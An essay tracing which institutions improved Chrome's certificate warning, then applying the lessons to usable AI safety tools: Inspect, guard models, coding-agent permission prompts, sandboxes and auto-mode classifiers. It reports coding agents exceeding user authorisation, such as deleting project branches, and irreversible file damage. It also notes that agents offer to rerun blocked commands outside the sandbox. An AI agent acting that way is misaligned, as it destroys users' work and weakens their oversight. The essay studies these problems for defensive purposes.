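SOUPS, government grants, Carnegie Mellon's lab and Google's embedded team all had some part in the history of Chrome's certificate warning, so each is a possible cause of the rise in the warning's adherence rate. An institution deserves credit only if the warning would have been worse, or would have improved later, without it.

### Six questions

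One way to test whether an institution made follow-on work happen is to take a change that shipped and ask who had the idea, who did the work, who paid, where they published it and who could release it to users. Those answers show only who was involved, so we also need to ask what would probably have happened without each of them. CHI might have accepted a paper that SOUPS rejected, but nobody else could have put a new warning into Chrome if Google had rejected it.

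We can't observe how the 2000s would have gone without SOUPS, but dates and rival products provide some evidence. Dates can rule out a cause, since a conference talk can't have prompted a release that happened months earlier. If a company without a usable security team shipped an improvement similar to its rival's, such a team is probably less essential than it seems.

The table applies the first five questions to three chains of events. Android's certificate settings file is the example for the work on developers because, unlike most of the simple cryptographic libraries, it came after the research.

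| | Chrome's certificate warning | Microsoft's NEAT card | Android's certificate settings file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Firefox's lower clickthrough rate and published advice on warnings | Product teams' questions, and advice from researchers and colleagues | Probably the 2013 proposal by Sascha Fahl's team |
| Work | Embedded team at Google, with university co-authors | Central team at Microsoft | Google's Android engineers |
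| Money | Google | Microsoft | Google, for the feature itself |
| Publication | USENIX Security 2013, CHI 2014, CHI 2015 | SOUPS 2011, as a poster | The proposal, at the security conference ACM CCS in 2013 |
| Power to release | Chrome team | Each product group | Google |
| Result | Adherence rose from 37% to 62% | No measured change in any warning | Shipped in Android 7 in 2016 |

### Chrome's warning without each institution

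None of the three main papers on Chrome's warnings appeared at SOUPS, and no conference can have prompted the release of the new warning, which had been in the ordinary version of Chrome for eight months when the team presented it at CHI in April 2015. The paper also reached the certificate industry before the conference. In January, Coclin (2015) sent it from a Symantec address, in a message titled *Paper on SSL warnings*, to the mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules.

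SOUPS did affect the research behind the warning. Of the 40 references in the 2015 paper by Felt and colleagues, five are to work presented there. One is the 2011 replication of *Crying Wolf*, in which many participants said the laboratory had influenced them. Akhawe and Felt used that finding to argue that researchers should study warnings in the field, and the 2014 experiment started from the same premise. Reviewers elsewhere tended to reject replications for lack of novelty, so this one might not have been published without SOUPS. Google had the data to run field studies anyway, but the replication gave its researchers a published reason to distrust laboratory studies.

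The evidence that Carnegie Mellon made follow-on work happen is mixed. Felt trained at Berkeley, but two of Felt's three co-authors on the 2014 experiment, Reeder and Almuhimedi, came from Carnegie Mellon. Felt had also written a paper at Berkeley with Egelman, another Carnegie Mellon graduate, on how software should ask for permission. Cranor co-wrote six of the 40 works that the 2015 paper cites.

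These studies supplied some of the design advice. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) recommended that a certificate warning emphasise one clear course of action and suggested making it red. Google's team followed the advice about a clear course of action but rejected the colour. It might have found the advice it followed without Carnegie Mellon, because researchers who study labels on medicines and household products had long recommended clear instructions.

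The Carnegie Mellon group also did not draw the conclusion that Google later acted on, that a better warning was possible. When *Crying Wolf* came out, Cranor told SC Magazine that "computer security warnings are not an effective way of addressing computer security". But the group's own data already gave a reason to think warnings could be improved, since Firefox 3's design stopped more people than Internet Explorer 7's did. Cranor's lab later won a grant to design better dialogs, but Google released a better certificate warning first.

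Unlike Google, Mozilla had no embedded usable security team, yet Akhawe and Felt found that Firefox's warning turned back more people than Chrome's. Judging by the 2013 experiment, copying Firefox's warning would probably have raised Chrome's adherence by about 12 points. The warning Google's team designed raised it by about 25 points on release. The two figures come from different years, but they suggest that a company could have got roughly half the improvement by copying a competitor, as long as someone noticed the gap.

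Some of the credit belongs to Felt, who founded the team as well as leading it, according to the NDSS Symposium. Google might have hired someone else with similar interests, but it had run Chrome for years without such a team.

None of the three Felt papers acknowledges a grant, so Google evidently paid for the work. Public money had earlier paid for some of the studies Felt's team consulted and for the lab where two of its members trained. Without those grants, Google could still have afforded the experiments, but it would have had fewer experienced people to hire.

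### The card and the settings file

The card would not exist without Microsoft's central team, but warnings might have changed just as much without either. Internet Explorer's own developers made the best-documented improvement to a Microsoft warning, the phishing page in Internet Explorer 8, two years before the card was first published.

The evidence from after the card is mixed. Akhawe and Felt cite a Microsoft employee's statement from May 2011 that fewer than 5% of people clicked through Internet Explorer's warning about malicious downloads. That is an excellent rate, but it comes without a comparison, and Reeder and colleagues don't mention it in their account of NEAT. Shostack, who co-wrote that account, later used SPRUCE on the Shostack + Friends Blog to review a Windows warning about a link in the Downloads folder. He couldn't tell what harm the link might do or why Windows was showing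 the warning at all. One bad dialog is weak evidence about a company that ships hundreds, and people who had never seen the card may have written it.

The card's most traceable influence is on a competitor, Google, whose Chrome team cited NEAT when it decided that its warning needed a clear instruction. The Register (2012) had also publicised the guidance outside Microsoft by then. However, Reeder had co-written the card and was now working on Chrome, so the advice could have reached Google without the poster or the press.

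In Android's case, the 2013 proposal's contribution is less certain than Google's, since Google's engineers could have come up with a settings file themselves. Google would probably have restricted home-made certificate checks at some point even without the proposal, though perhaps later or in a clumsier way. If Google had not acted, the proposal would have depended on thousands of app developers choosing to adopt it, and those who most needed it were the least likely to be looking for it.

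Chrome's warning went from experiment to release in about a month because the change lay entirely inside Google's own product. Google had less control over Certificate Transparency, a system for quickly discovering certificates that an issuer should not have granted. It became a standard in 2013 but took years to gain wide support. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, including Felt, explain that browsers could not start requiring it of all websites at once because that might break many of them.

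### Crises, competition and telemetry

Perhaps none of these institutions was the real cause, and something else produced both them and the better products.

Public alarm over the security crises of the early 2000s probably explains why there was money for security in general. Gates's memo, the National Science Foundation's first security programme, the CHI workshop and the Airlie House conference all date from 2001 to 2003. But the alarm is a poor explanation for usable security in particular, because Whitten and Tygar, and Adams and Sasse, had published their studies in 1999. It explains even less about Google's redesign of a warning in 2014.

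Competition between browsers could have pushed vendors to improve their warnings, and it may well have led Google to spend heavily on Chrome's security, but it didn't show anyone which design would work. Mozilla hoped that its 2019 redesign would keep people from switching browsers, but a weak warning could serve that goal as well as a strong one, since a person whom Firefox turns away from a site can open it in Chrome. The browser makers also cooperated more than rivals usually do. For example, the designer of Firefox's warning let Felt and colleagues copy it.

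Telemetry is the strongest rival explanation for the follow-on work. Google knew that its SSL warning was failing before anyone published a study of it. In July 2012, a Chrome engineer reported in ImperialViolet's *SSL interstitial bypass rates* that people bypassed the warning 61.6% of the time, averaged over five randomly chosen days. Without telemetry there would have been no comparison with Firefox and no field experiment. Yet the warning stayed the same for two more years. The engineer's figure showed that people usually continued, but not whether the cause was the warning, the users or the false alarms. Felt's team was needed to separate these causes.

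Microsoft provides a rough check on all three explanations. It went through the same crises, competed in the same browser market and counted how often its warnings blocked people, but its central team has no measured improvement to show. The developers of Internet Explorer, who owned their code, did change their warning. This suggests that owning the code matters in addition to the pressures both companies faced, though the companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

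### How often industry takes up research

Success stories make research look more influential than it is, so it helps to know how often industry uses human–computer interaction research in general. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) searched US patents for citations to this research. Inventors must disclose relevant earlier work, including academic papers, and patent examiners add more.

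The team matched 23,432 papers, published between 1980 and 2018 at CHI and three other leading venues, to the patents that cite them. Patents had cited 20.1% of these papers, compared with 13.4% across 20 venues sponsored by the same professional body. Both shares are high compared with about 1.5% for science overall and 7.7% for biomedicine, although those figures come from studies that used somewhat different counting methods. Lawyers and examiners often add the citations on a patent's front page, so citations in the main text are better evidence that the inventor used the work. Only 4.1% of the papers from the four leading venues were cited in a patent's main text.

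Industry was also slow, with patents citing papers that were 10.5 years old on average. The lag stayed below 6.3 years when inventors cited their own papers, but for other patents it had passed 14.6 years by 2018. Academic citations to a paper usually peaked before its first patent citation, at an average of 5.7 years after publication compared with 7.5.

This is only a rough base rate for usable security. SOUPS is not among the 20 venues, and patents favour new systems and input techniques over the behavioural findings that make up much of the field. If patents cited SOUPS papers at the average rate for the 20 venues, they would eventually cite three or four of the 27 papers from 2019. A clearer warning or a safer default can ship without a patent, and many patents never become products. Cao and colleagues say they have no causal evidence on why industry takes up some papers and not others.

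The lags in usable security fit the patent data, which suggest that ideas spread faster when the people who had them move too. Microsoft revised its phishing warning within about a year of Egelman's study, and Egelman had worked there as an intern. Chrome's new warning came five years after *Crying Wolf*, and one of that study's authors had worked on the experiments for the warning. Apple introduced privacy labels eleven years after the SOUPS paper that proposed something similar, and no one is known to have brought the idea to Apple. All three cases ended in a product, so they can't show how often research leads to one.

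### More research and changed products

Each percentage below is a judgement of the probability that the world would be clearly worse off in that respect if the institution had never existed and its money and people had gone elsewhere.

| Institution | Less follow-on research without it | Fewer improved products without it |
|---|---|---|
| Government grants | 90% | 50% |
| Carnegie Mellon's lab | 80% | 50% |
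| The lab's 2009 training grant | 45% | 10% |
| SOUPS | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft's central team | 10% | 25% |
| Google's embedded team | 70% | 90% |

For research, grants come first because university studies need paid students, and companies had little reason to fund studies of other people's products. SOUPS gets a lower figure because CHI and USENIX Security also published good work on the subject. The best reason to credit it is that it published replications and repeated surveys, which those venues had less reason to take. The study of 2019 papers found that researchers rarely carry out one another's suggestions, but it didn't count replications, so it doesn't weaken this case. Google's team also ranks high for research. Only a browser company could have shown that people responded better to 25 million real warnings than laboratory studies had predicted, and Mozilla's designers built on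 what the team published.

For products, the embedded team is the only institution that is hard to replace. Its score is 90% rather than higher because Firefox had a better warning without an embedded team. Grants and Carnegie Mellon's lab each score 50%, mostly because of the people they trained. The training grant scores much lower than the lab because it came too late to explain Egelman's or Reeder's career.

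The figure for Microsoft's central team is the least certain in the table, because the published record would not show whether anyone used its card. A card that made a few hundred dialogs slightly clearer would have helped many people without leaving any trace in publications.

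## Tools that make AI safety easier for developers

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, and a growing part of it falls to ordinary developers. An electricity company might, for example, add a chatbot to its website and rent the language model, the program that generates the replies, from an AI company. Its own developers still have to test what the chatbot tells customers, screen the messages that pass through it, and supervise the AI tools that write some of their code. Software exists to help with all of this, but it varies widely in developer ergonomics, meaning how little effort and knowledge it requires and how little it interrupts the developer.

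### Testing a model with Inspect

Inspect is a free Python framework for testing language models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, released it in 2024. A developer installs Inspect and the AI company's own package, supplies an access key and writes a task. Leaving out the import lines, a test of whether the chatbot ever tells customers to click past a certificate warning could be this short:

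```python
@task
def certificate_advice():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("questions.csv"),
        solver=[system_message("chatbot.txt"), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_qa(),
    )
```

The dataset is a spreadsheet of customers' questions, each with a note on what a good reply contains. The solver sends the model the chatbot's standing instructions and a question. The scorer has a language model grade the reply. Inspect saves every question, reply and grade in a log that the developer can read in a browser.

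In Inspect, the model under test grades its own replies unless the developer names another model, a default that is easy to miss. This is practical because a second model might need a second account. But the code runs without a warning, as PyCrypto's did, and a model that gives bad advice about certificates may also fail to mark that advice as wrong. Inspect also runs each question only once by default, although a chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next.

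Inspect better handles another risk, which arises in tests that let the model run commands outside a sandbox. If the developer gives the model Inspect's command-line tool without setting up a sandbox, the test stops with an error. Green and Smith had asked for this kind of visible failure in cryptographic libraries.

Most of the upkeep is outside Inspect itself. AI companies retire models, and scores become hard to compare when the model or the test changes. Someone also has to write questions that resemble what customers ask. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers ready-made benchmarks, but a developer would learn little about a billing chatbot from a benchmark of hacking skill.

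Download counts and GitHub stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects, don't measure whether people use such a framework correctly. One team's automated builds can download the same package many times a day, and adding a star takes one click. The experiment on Python's cryptographic libraries is a better model. Researchers could give developers a chatbot with a known fault, ask them to write a test for it, and score first whether the test ran and then whether it found the fault.

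### Guard models and false alarms

A guard model is a language model that classifies text as acceptable or harmful. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and Google and IBM have released similar models. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Llama Guard reads a user's message or a chatbot's reply and labels it safe or unsafe, adding a code for the type of harm if it is unsafe.

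The developer has to run the guard model or pay someone to run it, send it every message, and write the code that acts on the label. There is no default for that last step. Labeling a reply unsafe does not block it, so if the developer only records the labels, unsafe replies still reach users.

Llama Guard's built-in list of harms does not include bad advice about certificate warnings. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a written policy along with the text they check. The electricity company can therefore change its rule by rewriting a paragraph, without retraining a model. It also takes on the work of writing the policy, testing it on examples and revising it when it gives odd results.

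OpenAI worked on these models with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit founded in February 2025 to build safety tools that companies can share. Its projects include a rules engine based on one that the chat service Discord built for itself. A small company gets software it could not have afforded to write, but it still needs someone to set the rules and review the content they flag.

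False alarms are the most likely reason for developers to give up on a safety filter. In an invented example, customers send 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. A developer who checks the first twenty will probably find one or two problems and may reasonably stop checking. The filter's error rates are low, but harmful messages are so rare that most alarms are still false. Chrome's certificate warnings had the same problem.

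When OpenAI trained an AI reviewer to look for faults in code, it chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more faults in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed."

### What a coding agent asks, and when

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. The agent shows a permission prompt before certain actions. Unlike a test or filter, which developers choose to write or install, the prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else, much as a certificate warning interrupts someone paying a bill.

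The prompts exist because agents do real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for running an agent with no prompts.) The harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where they could tell whether it was. They also found that prompts give people too little information, showing the command but not what it will do to the files. A command that builds the project looks harmless, yet it may run code from packages the developer has never opened.

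Default protections vary by agent. The table shows the defaults that Zhong and colleagues recorded in spring 2026. Its two middle columns cover the agents' own file tools, and the last column covers commands.

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Off |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes | On |
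| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Off |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks | Off |

A developer who switches from Gemini CLI to Cursor may never notice that Cursor lets its agent access files outside the project without asking, while Gemini CLI blocks that access. Browsers similarly differed in how long they remembered an accepted certificate.

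When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in March 2026, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file change and every command. The company called this safe, but it meant that nobody could start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, but large organisations still had to switch it on.

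### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company had reason to think approval prompts would work in Claude Code: the typical user is a developer who can read commands and knows which ones delete things. Yet within weeks of the launch, approval fatigue set in, and users stopped paying attention to what they approved. The company's telemetry showed that users approved about 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

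Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considered most of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. The OpenAI paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of the company's own users had written a similarly broad rule. A developer who writes such a rule in a moment of annoyance also approves commands that may not come up for months.

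Developers' 97% approval rate for agent requests doesn't measure carelessness, and neither does the 70% rate at which Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings in 2013. Developers have usually asked for the work the agent is trying to do, and most of its requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in one snapshot, so a perfectly attentive person might approve nearly as many.

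Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. This shows that they read some requests, but they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because it is dangerous. To learn whether developers notice danger, someone has to show them a dangerous request and see what they do.

### Fewer prompts

Companies have tried two ways to reduce the number of permission prompts. One is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, so the agent has to ask permission only to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than agents without one. The two companies measured their own products from different starting points, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better.

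The other way is automatic approval, which OpenAI added on top of a sandbox. In its snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Interruptions fell from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction, which is close to the company's general figure of about 200.

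Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of instructions for Codex users, advises people who see too many approval requests to first adjust the sandbox to fit their routine work, rather than teach the reviewer to keep approving the same things. That is good advice, but developers have to understand the sandbox's settings to follow it.

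Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked a project's tests or stopped it from building. Several agents then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some people turn the sandbox off. In *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the agent didn't always retry a blocked command properly after the user had approved it. The suggested remedy was to go back to the older lists of approved commands. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* had presented the sandbox as better than making those lists more detailed.

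A sandbox can also cover less than its user assumes. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands but not the agent's own file tools or connected outside services. A developer who sees that the sandbox is on has no particular reason to suspect these gaps.

The editor Zed runs its AI agent's commands in a sandbox by default, so they can't change files outside the project or use the network. Developers don't have to turn the sandbox on themselves, but they still have to decide later what to let through.

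### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To compare its classifier with human judgement, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

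| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode caught 937, or 89%. All of these prompts called for a refusal, so the testers' 13.6% is an adherence rate. Chrome's old certificate warning had an adherence rate of 37%, even though many of those warnings were false alarms. As a second check on auto mode, the testers would have caught only six more commands, for a total of 943.

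Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people stop noticing something they see repeatedly. But testers who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who were clicking quickly from the start. The comparison is sound only if the vendor randomly chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

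The study probably makes people look less careful than they are at work, since the testers had no files of their own to lose. Laboratory studies of browser warnings had the same weakness. Anthropic also stood to gain from the result, because agents that stop less often get more done. But a 75-point gap is much too large for these problems to explain completely.

Auto mode does less well against the agent's own misjudgements. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting project branches after a vague request to tidy up. The classifier missed 17% of them, and because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

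The miss rate results partly from a decision to reduce false alarms. The classifier's first stage is fast and flags actions readily. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of ordinary work. A second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

These false alarms are less disruptive than a browser's. A Chrome user has to deal with a mistaken warning, but when auto mode blocks a harmless command, the agent usually tries another way, and the developer hears about it only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

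In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic wrote that the feature was meant for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who read each one carefully. A few months later it became the default for both groups. The experiment suggests that the careful group is small, which is a good argument for the change, but developers in that group now have to know to switch back to the prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

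### Rules written in advance

Users could settle most permission questions beforehand instead of answering each prompt or leaving the decision to a model. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving things like email, purchases and files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for. One group decided on each action themselves, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

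The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked about 14 points fewer than the automatic reviewer.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan doesn't claim to know which design feature caused the difference, because the three versions differed in several ways. Participants mostly postponed their decisions, although advance rules are usually meant to help people make firm ones while they are calm.

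### What developers say they do

Neither experiment observed working developers on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't describe its testers as developers, and Yan deliberately excluded people with software backgrounds. The evidence on developers comes mostly from surveys.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain wider powers. One interviewee said why skipping the prompts was tempting: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

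Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how they reviewed the agent's code and how they handled its requests to take actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. People who review code carefully therefore don't seem to review requests more carefully. But users who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

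Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. This is bad news for a company that plans to solve the problem with awareness training, as the Swiss security managers did with phishing.

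Both surveys depend on volunteers describing their own behaviour, which developers can misjudge. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. Wu and colleagues also discarded 380 of their 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too fast, so their results describe the more patient respondents.

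*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses records of actual decisions, though these were about finished code rather than prompts. As people reviewed more code changes written by agents, the share they approved rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share they sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers may have grown less careful, or the agents may have improved. Reviewers also took longer to respond, which suggests they weren't rushing, but the delay could mean that their queues had grown.

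### What browser warnings can and can't teach

The Chrome team got its biggest improvement from opinionated design. On a permission prompt, that would mean a bright "Reject" button. This would probably do more harm than good, because most requests are legitimate and the developer wants the work done. Permission prompts also appear far more often than certificate warnings, and a design that holds someone's attention once a month may not hold it every few minutes. Anthropic estimates that developers using its tools face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

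The team's work on false alarms and NEAT's rule that a warning should be necessary both transfer better. Sandboxes and automatic review apply that rule by removing prompts, but the companies have published more about how many prompts they removed than about how people handle the rest. The remaining prompts should be for the most dangerous requests. A developer who rarely sees a prompt may read it properly, or may have forgotten how to judge one.

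In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often leave people to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer whose reasons they can't see or change. None of the proposed systems fully combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that works the same way every time.

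When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half wanted limits on what an agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. Zhong and colleagues have built a file system that offers all three. It holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent and the user what each command did. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the file system, and with fewer interruptions. In 8 of 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the user could still refuse the changes. Developers still have to check the agent's work, but they can inspect the results of a command instead of judging a command that is hard to interpret.

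Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) tried to adjust how often a coding agent checks in to suit each developer. They surveyed 21 software engineers, most of them with long experience, and 11 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones. Their agent, *Hedwig*, uses a developer's past approvals and refusals to learn when to ask. In a small test, it caught all four changes that a cautious developer would want to see but also made two unnecessary prompts. Claude Code with written instructions caught two of the four.

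The cautious developer in that test was an invented profile, and another AI model judged which changes the agent should ask about. Real developers are harder to learn from. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as settled preferences, because the person may just be tired. An agent trained on the testers' approvals in Anthropic's study would have learned to stop asking about dangerous commands.

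## Venues, funding and teams for usable AI safety

Usable security took about a decade after 1999 to get a symposium, grants, training and company teams. These already existed when researchers began working on usable AI safety, which aims to make AI safety measures easy for people to use correctly, and their work has used some of them. The table shows the situation in December 2026. "None known" does not rule out a team, since a company can employ one without announcing it.

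| In usable security | Nearest equivalent in AI safety | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A symposium of its own | Papers and workshops at SOUPS and elsewhere | In part, with no dedicated yearly meeting known |
| Grants that name usability | A US security programme that covers both usable security and AI | In part |
| Doctoral training | Fellowships with individual mentors, and a German professorship in usable safety | In part |
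| A central advisory team | ROOST, the non-profit that builds shared safety tools | In part |
| An embedded team | The product teams behind Claude Code and Codex | Yes, for permission prompts |
| Experiments on developers | Mostly surveys and interviews | In part |

### Where the research appears

SOUPS already accepts some usable AI safety research. Its 2026 call for papers invites studies of developers, so a paper on how they respond to an AI agent's permission requests would fit, since granting permission is a security decision. A study of whether developers notice bad advice from a billing chatbot would fit less well because it may not involve security or privacy.

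The 2025 programme includes a survey by Jan Tolsdorf and colleagues of how 123 Americans saw the safety of AI chatbots. The team sorted them into Hesitant Skeptics, Cautious Trusters and Confident Adopters. People who used chatbots more often trusted them more and saw less risk in them, though a survey can't show which came first. Michelle Mazurek, who had worked on the experiments with Android and Python developers, was a co-author, but this study was about members of the public. At the same meeting, a Google team reported that 35% of the security incident summaries written by language models left out critical details and 42% contained inaccuracies. The 18 security analysts in the study did better with the models as assistants, which saved them effort and made the summaries easier to read.

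The *Workshop on Designing Human-AI Teaming for Security* (HATS, 2026) took up the same kind of work at SOUPS in August. Its ten organisers, all from universities and research institutes in Switzerland and Germany, worried that human oversight erodes as AI systems act more independently. They asked for position papers of two to four pages on how people and AI systems should make cybersecurity decisions together. Security staff are the obvious people to study, but a developer who has to judge an agent's command faces a similar problem. The organisers scheduled the workshop for the same afternoon as the one on the field's impact, so nobody could attend both in full.

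Research on developers who build on other companies' models came later. In usable security, *Developers Are Users Too* appeared in 2015, but *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reported that nobody had investigated how such developers see AI safety or what they do about it. By the end of 2026 there were several surveys and interview studies on coding agents alone.

Some researchers have started with end users, as usable security did. *Safety Nudges* (2026) presents a tool that shows chatbot users a notice when a reply seems overconfident, flattering, manipulative or too humanlike. The researchers tested it with 45 people during their everyday chatbot use and examined several questions, including whether the notices were relevant and whether people changed their behaviour. They want independent tools, designers and users to share responsibility for AI safety with the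 companies that make the models. Like a password manager, such a tool doesn't need a vendor's permission, but it gives people one more thing to read while they are trying to do something else.

Other usable security venues are also open to AI researchers. The 2026 call for USEC, published by the NDSS Symposium, explicitly invites them, along with economists and psychologists, and encourages papers whose authors come from several fields. An invitation may not be enough to bring AI and usable security researchers together. *Who understands alignment anyway* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes HCI researchers' criticism of how machine learning researchers define alignment (the goal of making models act on human values and preferences), and that criticism is older than the term.

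### What the funders ask for

A study of whether developers who install a guard model block the replies it labels unsafe would need a few hundred developers, a realistic task and perhaps two years of a doctoral student's time.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, would probably turn down a proposal on usable AI safety. Its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, excludes near-term product engineering and model safeguards such as input and output filters. The agenda concentrates on what models learn and how they behave in new conditions, but it includes some questions about people, such as how the known biases of human judges affect the supervision of AI systems.

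Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in early 2025 under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, and the foundation expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. None of the areas concerns usability or the adoption of safety measures. The closest is about AI systems that trick their human raters into giving them undeserved scores. The foundation explained that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance. It expected to fund some work outside the list, so the guard model study would have had a chance, but applicants on the 21 topics had priority.

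The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, or about £450,000 each on average. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them.

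The Alignment Project's cognitive science programme is the part closest to usable security. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers people who score a model's answers, judge debates between models, and audit suspicious activity. One of its questions is how to keep auditors alert when nearly everything they see is harmless. Testers in Anthropic's experiment faced the same problem when a dangerous command turned up among ordinary ones, so research on auditors could also improve permission prompts. The institute also wants trials that make auditing cheap and effective, including when the auditor doesn't know the code. These questions don't cover whether outside developers install and configure safety tools correctly, which the guard model study would measure.

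Unlike the National Science Foundation's early security grants, the project offers successful applicants access to private investors who might turn their results into commercial products. Applications have closed, and the institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

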